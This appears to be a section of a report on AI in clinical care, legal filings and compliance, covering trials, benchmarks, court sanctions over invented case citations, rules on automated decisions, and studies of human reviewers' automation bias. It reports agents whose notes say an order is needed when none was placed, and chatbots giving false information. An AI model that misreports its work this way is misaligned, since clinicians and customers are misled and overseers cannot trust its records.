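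Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that patients cannot always tell good medical advice from bad. In Boston, the supervising doctor spoke to each patient right after the chat with AMIE to correct any errors, and a second doctor saw them within days. The results therefore support using AMIE to prepare for an appointment, but do not show what would happen if patients acted on its advice alone.

### Fewer errors in the notes, no proven gain for patients

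Two large studies have examined AI Consult, the program that prompted Njeri to check the boy's heart, at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. The network relies on clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and often no specialist to ask. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check each patient's record in the background as they fill it in, but the clinician makes every decision. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow mark offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red mark is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing the visit.

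*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in early 2025, about half of them with clinicians who had the program. Doctors read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each belonged to. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse and report it.

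These doctors read only the notes and never saw the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. The raters also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (June 2026), reports a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Of the 103 clinical officers, 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. Treatment failure included deaths and symptoms that had not cleared up.

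NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which seems to contradict these numbers. The decrease appears only after an adjustment for each patient's clinic and clinician. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where the AI group was larger, a benefit would not show in the raw figures. Even after the adjustment, the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

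Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits did find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan more often in the group with AI. This had little visible effect on patients, and the two studies together suggest that most treatment errors did no harm that showed up within two weeks. The error reductions that Korom and colleagues report imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial, perhaps because many common illnesses get better on their own. A program could therefore prevent many errors and barely change how many patients recover.

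Such a low failure rate also makes a benefit hard to prove. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A better model might have a larger effect, but its benefit would still be hard to prove.

Clinicians often did not fully follow the program's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In the earlier study, Penda had coached its staff and told them how their responses to warnings compared with their colleagues'. In that study's AI group, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the program, so its results may understate what the program can do when managers promote it.

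However, the experts rated 4% of the warnings as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so following every one would have been a mistake. A clinician who can recognize these warnings is therefore still useful. The trial tested only clinicians working with the AI, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o would perform alone.

### Agents working in medical records

An agent working in a medical record has to find the relevant facts itself and then act on them. *PhysicianBench* tests this with 100 tasks that Liu and colleagues adapted from real consultations and a panel of doctors reviewed. In an example on the researchers' website, the agent looks up a patient's cholesterol results and heart scan, puts the ten-year risk of heart disease at 18% and orders a strong statin. The average task takes 27 tool calls. The agents work in test copies of real patients' records, with identifying details removed,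 and a program checks whether the correct orders exist at the end.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was the best of 12 models, completing 46% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three of its runs on 28% of the tasks. That figure would have been about 10% if every task had been equally hard, so its successes were again concentrated on certain tasks.

Older models had done better on simpler work. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 70% of the tasks in MedAgentBench, an earlier test in the same kind of record system. Most of those tasks have a single step, such as finding one lab result or placing one order. As in the office benchmarks, success on single steps did not carry over to whole workflows.

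GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 rarely reached a wrong medical conclusion. More often they left something out, such as a dose, a plan for monitoring the patient or a safety warning. They also wrote in their notes that a patient needed a drug or test but did not order it. This mistake is dangerous because a doctor who read only the note would assume the order existed. A harness could catch it by comparing the note with the orders before the agent stops. A rule that detects a missing monitoring plan is harder to write, because what a patient needs depends on the illness and the drug.

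The benchmark counts a task as failed if any part is missing, and it compares models only with one another. Doctors might not complete every task either. The 46% is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent is better or worse than a doctor, but it is good evidence that somebody has to check the agent's work.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Prescribing is normally reserved for human experts, so an AI system that renews prescriptions by itself needs special permission. Utah has given the company Doctronic this permission. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood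 pressure, diabetes and depression.

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains how a patient renews a prescription for $4. The system confirms who the patient is and that they are in Utah. A chatbot then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines, changes in health and whether the patient has been taking the drug as prescribed. The system looks for warning signs and drug interactions, and passes any problem to a human clinician. If it finds none, it sends the prescription straight to a pharmacy.

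Utah has kept the riskier decisions with people. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* does not allow the AI to issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive drugs, or change a treatment plan. Renewing a prescription is easier because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the remaining task is to notice whether anything has changed.

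Doctors also review the first renewals before they take effect, but accounts differ on how many. Dinsmore says they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* refers to the first 250 patients. Spreading 250 patients over 192 drugs would leave most of the drugs almost untested. Even 250 renewals in one class with no serious mistake would be compatible with a true rate of about one serious mistake in 80 renewals.

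Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the pilot's first five months, when doctors still reviewed the AI's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would approve about 65 renewals in every 1,000 requests that a doctor would not. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, but Utah has begun an independent review.

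Doctronic's earlier evidence is less relevant to renewals. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a company study in which Doctronic's AI reached the same diagnosis as a clinician in four of five urgent-care cases and a compatible treatment plan in 99%. Those patients had new complaints, whereas a renewal system has to detect slow changes, such as declining kidney function, in patients who may feel well.

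A patient may not know about a change like that, which raises the question of whether the AI should see their medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require this access. It weighed the advantages of access against the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription, which may also be incomplete. This comparison is fair for judging the AI against current practice, but a clinician who knows the patient may remember something that is in neither the questionnaire nor the record.

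The 91% agreement rate is not enough to decide when doctors can stop reviewing renewals, because it treats a disagreement over an overdue routine blood test the same as one over a drug that has become dangerous. Utah would need to know how serious the 9% of disagreements were, and how often doctors make similar mistakes when they renew prescriptions themselves.

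## Court records, tool tests and rules on legal and compliance decisions

AI errors in legal work leave an unusually detailed public record because lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes in each other's court filings, and judges publish decisions about the worst ones.

### Invented cases in court filings

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions from around the world in which a party relied on material that generative AI had invented, usually a citation to a case that does not exist. It listed 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the count was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the AI vendor Vaquill. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 individual errors. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were false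 descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material fabricated by AI. It leaves out fake citations from other causes and uses of AI that went well. Charlotin also depends partly on readers to send him cases.

The number of cases in the database is roughly

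$$C = N \times h \times d,$$

where $N$ is the number of court filings, $h$ is the share that contain invented AI material, and $d$ is the share of those that somebody notices, a judge writes about and Charlotin finds. Only $C$ is known. The 2,184 cases could come from about 2,700 faulty filings if 80% of them reach the database, or from about 44,000 if 5% do. A rising count could mean that lawyers are making more mistakes, or that judges have become better at catching them.

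It is also unclear whether the problem is growing. Legal Reader counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the first quarter was unusually high. Courts take months to rule and Charlotin may find decisions late, so the figures for recent quarters may still rise.

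British counts differ because they include different things. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries in October, but it includes suspected and disputed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau also counted other problems with AI, such as a case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence.

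People without a lawyer account for 64% of Lee's entries and 60% of the American cases that LawDistrict analysed. This does not show that they make more mistakes than lawyers who use the same tools, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

### The Ayinde judgment

Frederick Ayinde took the London Borough of Haringey to court for failing to house him while it reviewed a decision about his housing needs. His barrister, Sarah Forey, wrote that the law required the council to provide housing during the review, when the law only allowed it to. She cited a case in support, *El Gendi*, which does not exist. The citation number she gave belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates.

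New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that Ayinde's court papers cited five fictitious cases. The judge could not establish that AI had produced them, but he ordered the legal team to pay costs and referred them to their regulators. A reader who trusted the citations would have misunderstood the council's duty, though Ayinde's lawyers had called them "cosmetic errors".

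In June 2025 a higher panel considered this case together with another one. Giving the court's judgment in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court decided against contempt proceedings in both cases. The court also warned the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms that judges would in future ask what they had done to prevent such errors.

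### One brief, from drafting to sanction

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, shows how an error can survive several chances to correct it. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of the companies the toy business Flycatcher was suing. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claim. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he found cases through an internet search, ran the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases did not exist.

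Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed the errors within two days. Judge Katherine Polk Failla writes in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that MacMull emailed Feldman a list of the faulty citations and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he had given up a costly subscription to a legal database and could not verify some of the cases. He then asked MacMull to check a revised brief and falsely told him that he had already notified the court. MacMull reported the errors to the judge on 26 June.

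Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his answer, he compared legal writing to the work of scribes in ancient libraries and included another false quotation. He attributed it to a well-known ruling on invented citations, but the words came from a law firm's article about that ruling. In August, two weeks before a hearing, he submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case. He had meant to cite a real case, which he had cited correctly in earlier papers.

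In February 2026 Failla found that Feldman had acted in bad faith. She struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on its defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company's remaining remedy would be to sue its own lawyer. In October the judge awarded MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

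Failla penalised Feldman for repeatedly refusing to check the AI's results. She did not object to the use of AI for legal research and writing. The default judgment is therefore not typical of what follows a single mistake, and other cases brought much lighter penalties. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which most of the judges responded to numerous false citations with only a reminder to be careful, while a dissenting judge called for sanctions.

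Three rounds of AI review evidently did not catch Feldman's invented cases. A Louisiana lawyer also relied on AI review, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). After a clerk found fabricated quotations in his first draft, he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result unread. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original and fined him $1,000. Looking up each citation in a database would have caught Feldman's invented cases, but a lookup shows only that a case exists, so someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

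### Tests of legal research

Tests of AI tools can give an error rate because the researchers know how many questions they asked. A Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, first released in 2024, tested commercial products that search legal sources before answering. It found false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, depending on the product, which undermined the hope that such searches would eliminate invented law. The products have changed since, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

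*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on longer work. Practising American lawyers wrote 413 research questions, each with a model answer and a list of criteria, nine on average. An agent has up to three hours to search the web and a database of court opinions and read what it finds. Its answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and every source it cites is genuine.

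| Model | Fully correct | Partial score | Fully correct without tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

The differences among the top three models are small enough to be due to chance. All 13 models tested came out between February and June 2026, so the results do not include GPT-6 Astra or other recent systems.

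As in the office benchmarks, agents got most of an answer right much more often than all of it. If Opus 4.8 had met each criterion independently 85% of the time, it would have been fully correct on about 23% of questions. It was fully correct nearly twice that often, which suggests that its omissions were concentrated in certain questions.

Across all models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most important criteria, such as the central legal conclusion. Other answers left out a particular statute or a controlling case. Another 4.3% met every criterion but failed because a cited web address was invalid or led to the wrong material. A lawyer could fix a bad link quickly but would notice a missing statute only if they knew it existed.

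One question concerned a Virginia haulage company that had leased two refrigerated trailers. The refrigeration failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the company wanted to stop paying the leasing firm. Opus 4.8 cited eight real authorities but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion after 174 tool calls but cited no sources, so a lawyer could not have checked the answer without redoing the research. Grok 4.3 never opened the database of court opinions and earned 76% of the credit.

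Agents had the most trouble with questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting rulings. They answered 20% of these correctly, compared with 30% of the others. Accuracy also varied by field, from 44% in health law to 15% in family law, so a law firm that tested an agent only on health law questions would overestimate the agent's accuracy on divorce questions.

Drozdov and colleagues do not report how practising lawyers score under the same conditions. The 42.9% therefore measures how often a careful reader would have to correct an agent's answer, but not whether a lawyer working alone would do better. A lawyer with three hours could also miss something the question's author considered essential.

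AI has matched or beaten lawyers on narrower work. In a Vals AI study published in October 2025, every AI product tested scored higher than a group of lawyers on legal research questions. Drozdov and colleagues had lawyers and language models apply 341 criteria to finished answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of lawyers 87% of the time, while the lawyers agreed with one another 83% of the time. The model's small lead may mean little, because the lawyers were compared with other individuals, and it is easier to agree with a majority than with one person. On whether a whole answer was correct, the model and the lawyers were about equally consistent. However, applying a list of criteria is easier than writing one, because someone has already decided what matters.

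The legal software company Harvey released a benchmark in May 2026 in which agents work with a fixed set of documents from a client's case. Drozdov and colleagues note that it also requires an answer to meet every criterion but does not require the agent to search American law as a whole. *LexRubric* (2026) tested 18 models on 649 Chinese legal tasks, including requests for advice and judicial examination questions, and concluded that open-ended tasks remain difficult. None of these tests covers negotiation or deciding which of several acceptable risks a client should take, because these tasks have no single correct answer.

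### What lawyers still have to do themselves

Professional rules allow lawyers to use AI but not to delegate their duties to it. The American Bar Association (ABA) Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how lawyers' existing duties apply when they use AI. ABA opinions are advisory, and each state adopts its own binding rules.

Competence requires lawyers to understand what a tool can and cannot do and to check its output as thoroughly as the task demands. A legal citation in a brief needs far more checking than a suggested title for a memo. The poor results on family law are a reason for lawyers in that field to check more.

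Confidentiality limits what a lawyer can type into an AI tool. The ABA advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a system that learns from user input, and a general clause in the client's contract is not enough. English judges' guidance warns against entering any non-public information into a public AI tool. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not covered by privilege, the rule that protects communications between lawyer and client from the other side. An opponent may therefore be able to obtain chatbot conversations that a client thought were private, which can harm the client's case.

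Senior lawyers are responsible for supervising how their staff use AI. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which supervision failed even though the firm's policy required lawyers to check AI output meticulously. A partner who had published on the dangers of not doing so used ChatGPT to write part of a brief and did not check the case it cited. She knew that other partners would review the brief, but the lead lawyer did not consider checking cases part of his final review. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. Assigning citation checks to one named person would have made it clear who was responsible, but that person would still have had to do them.

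In American federal courts, Rule 11 makes the lawyer who presents a filing responsible for it. *Mata v Avianca sanctions order*, the 2023 ruling from which Feldman claimed to quote, calls this a gatekeeping role. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a lawyer who let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. One filing still contained a chatbot's introduction to its revised text. The judge treated this as evidence that he had abandoned duties he could not delegate.

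Several lawyers can be responsible for the same brief. In a Delaware case reported in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026), the judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third had accepted responsibility for the errors and had received the brief at the last minute, but its late arrival did not remove his duty.

More recent rules state the duty to check more directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a change to Florida's court rules that requires filers to verify that cited authorities exist and citations are accurate. California passed a law in September 2026 that stops lawyers from handing core work over entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). Under these rules, an agent may prepare a brief, but a lawyer has to decide whether it is fit to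 file.

### A money-laundering alert

Compliance staff make sure a company follows the law, and in banks much of their work concerns money laundering. Suppose a student's account at a British bank receives £9,000 from six strangers in two days and sends nearly all of it to a cryptocurrency exchange. The student may be investing for friends or moving stolen money for a criminal.

| Step | What happens | Who or what can do it |
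|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitoring program flags the rapid movement of money from new senders. | Ordinary software |
| Triage | The bank decides whether the alert has an innocent explanation or needs investigation. | An agent can recommend a priority. |
| Investigation | The bank compares the payments with the student's income, past activity and links to other accounts. | An agent can collect and summarise the evidence. |
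| Assessment | An investigator considers whether the evidence gives grounds for suspicion. | An agent can draft the case for and against. |
| Decision | The bank decides whether to report the student to the National Crime Agency. | The bank's nominated officer |
| Filing | The bank submits the report and continues to monitor the account. | Software can fill in the form for approval. |

*AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes an agent for the investigation step, in which GPT-4o-mini answers an analyst's questions about a customer by searching a database of accounts and transactions. Its instructions require it to cite the data, avoid speculation and point out missing information. The analyst can see which tools it has used and reviews the result. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes adding counterfactual checks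 to triage, which test how a conclusion changes when the facts change. For example, a recommendation to investigate the student should depend on the payments and not on an irrelevant detail such as her name.

A missed fact matters most during triage. Suppose the student opened the account with the same phone as two customers whose accounts the bank has closed for fraud. If the agent overlooks this, it may accept that she is investing for friends and recommend closing the alert. An unnecessary investigation would take up some of an analyst's time, but nobody may look at a closed alert again. A bank that lets an agent close alerts therefore needs people to check a random sample of the closed ones, because reviewing only the cases that reach investigators would miss this mistake.

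British law holds a person responsible for the decision. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a nominated officer who receives an internal report must pass it to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable if it gives reasonable grounds for suspicion. Failing to do so is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the officer did not personally suspect anything. A summary that omits the shared phone could lead the officer to the wrong decision and make it harder to establish afterwards what the officer should have known.

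If the agent closes the alert, the nominated officer never receives the information. The bank then has to answer for its controls, because separate regulations require adequate ones. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms, said it planned to rely on existing rules rather than add new ones for AI. The existing rules include the regime that makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business. Buying an agent from a software company does not transfer that responsibility to the seller.

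The bank also has to keep its report secret, because warning the student could be a crime if the warning is likely to harm an investigation. As with the purchasing agent's secret price limit, it is safer to keep alerts away from any agent that answers customers' questions.

*AMLBench* (2026) tests agents on investigations of real cryptocurrency incidents. GPT-6 Astra needed 19 calls and 140,000 tokens for the Bancor case, but 354 calls and 7.1 million tokens for the case of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. A bank would therefore need different time and cost limits for simple and complex cases, or its agent might stop halfway through the complex ones. Effort is a poor guide to accuracy, however. In *Legal Research Bench*, Opus 4.8 did best with the fewest turns of any model, while Kimi K2.6 made about four times as many tool calls and was fully correct on only 15.5% of questions. Success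 on blockchain cases may also not carry over to the student's account, because blockchain transactions are public, while a bank's evidence includes private records and the customer's own explanations.

### Rules on automated decisions

European and Californian rules both try to stop companies from leaving certain decisions entirely to software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example in the regulation is the refusal of an online loan application. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the company must still let the person reach a human, give their view and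 contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The European Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even when the lender formally makes the final decision.

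By the same reasoning, an agent that only recommends may still be making the decision legally. In the terms used earlier, it prepares a decision for approval on paper but acts alone in practice. This depends on how much weight people give its recommendations. A bank could record how often its staff depart from the agent's advice, and why. Staff might rarely depart from the advice because it is good, so the bank would also need to check some of the approved decisions.

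Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, though requiring awareness does not remove the bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes many decisions about credit and employment, and tools that help judges research or apply the law. That last category does not cover a law firm's own research tool, so the lawyer's professional duties remain the main safeguard there.

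The EU postponed these duties shortly before they were due to take effect in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

California's No Robo Bosses Act limits how employers can use automated systems in decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result, using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result or finds it misleading,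 the employer can't use it.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a program that reads time records and identifies an employee as chronically absent, when the employee's file shows that the absences were protected leave. The program may count the absences correctly and still miss the fact that determines whether dismissal is lawful. A reviewer who looked only at the time records would miss it too. The Act permits review using the system's own data, which could leave such an error undiscovered.

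The dismissal that the agent Luna recommended in San Francisco took place before the Act takes effect, but it shows how the rule might work. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, so the company did not rely solely on Luna. It is harder to say whether the company relied primarily on Luna, because staff had influenced the recommendation and the Act does not define "primarily". If the Act applied, a person would have to corroborate the recommendation, and the employee's record of lateness would be strong evidence. The company would also have to tell the employee in writing that it had relied primarily on an automated system, and name a person to contact.

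The Act is narrower than the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the earlier bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and job assignments, and protected contractors as well as employees. Under the Act, an employer can still let software decide who gets the best shifts, though this may affect a worker's income as much as a formal penalty. A separate California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

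### When the chatbot gives the wrong answer

A company can also be liable for what an AI system tells a customer, even if the system makes no formal decision. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay. According to another page on its website, the reduction was not available after travel.

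Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

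A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and this one concerned an older chatbot that could only give information. An agent that can issue refunds or change bookings could cost a company more, because its mistakes may take effect before anyone checks them.

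## Experiments on people who review AI output

Laws that require human oversight are based on the assumption that a person checking an AI system's work will usually notice errors in it. Researchers can test this by giving reviewers output that contains known errors. Their main worry is automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review covering aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. If they are right, even a competent reviewer will miss errors when other work competes for attention.

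### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got sound recommendations, while the other half got ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

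*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a margin of error of about six points. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

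Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, participants were less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without AI. The trial's error rate was also unusually high. Doctors who see a mistake in one case out of 50 have less reason to be suspicious than doctors who see one in every two cases, so they might accept a larger share of the mistakes.

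Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors judged whether CORA's citations supported its answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

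In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor had been right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only eight of the 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and questions on which a source appears to back the wrong answer may be harder. Still, the result suggests that citations, a common safeguard meant to help people check answers, may also lead them to accept wrong ones.

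Pathologists were better at resisting wrong advice. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. This understates how often wrong advice misled experts, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

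Pathologists examine the tissue images themselves, so they have evidence independent of the AI. Someone who approves an agent's work may have only the agent's summary.

Laboratory experiments may also overstate how readily doctors copy AI in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors therefore showed no sign of pasting in the chatbot's conclusions, but the comparison does not show what they would have done with an incorrect conclusion.

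### Why a pair can do worse than the AI alone

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling correct output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and compared each human–AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. They expressed the difference as Hedges' *g*, which is approximately

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{pair}} - \bar{x}_{\text{best}}}{s},$$

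where the numerator is the difference between the average scores and $s$ is the typical spread of individual scores. The average was −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so pairs did slightly but clearly worse. Pairs improved on the better partner when people were better than the AI, and fell short of it when the AI was better.

The dermatology study shows how this can happen. Its published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more than the doctors achieved with its help. The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right, mostly because they kept their own first answer. To beat CORA, they would have needed to be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

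*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with an LLM and 74% for those without, while the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases but redesigned the tool, a customised version of GPT-4. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

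The 70 doctors in this trial averaged 75% with conventional resources, and 82% or 85% with the tool, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the doctors' scores with the tool. A better design evidently removed most of the shortfall, although doctors using the tool still did not outperform the AI alone.

Newer models have not clearly changed this. The doctors who used GPT-5.4 in Wu and colleagues' experiment also scored lower than many AI systems working alone. But these scores are averages over written cases and do not show whether the doctors or the models made the more dangerous mistakes.

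### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers also need to stay good at the work they review. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer might lose the ability to notice strategic omissions, because that ability comes from drafting hundreds of contracts.

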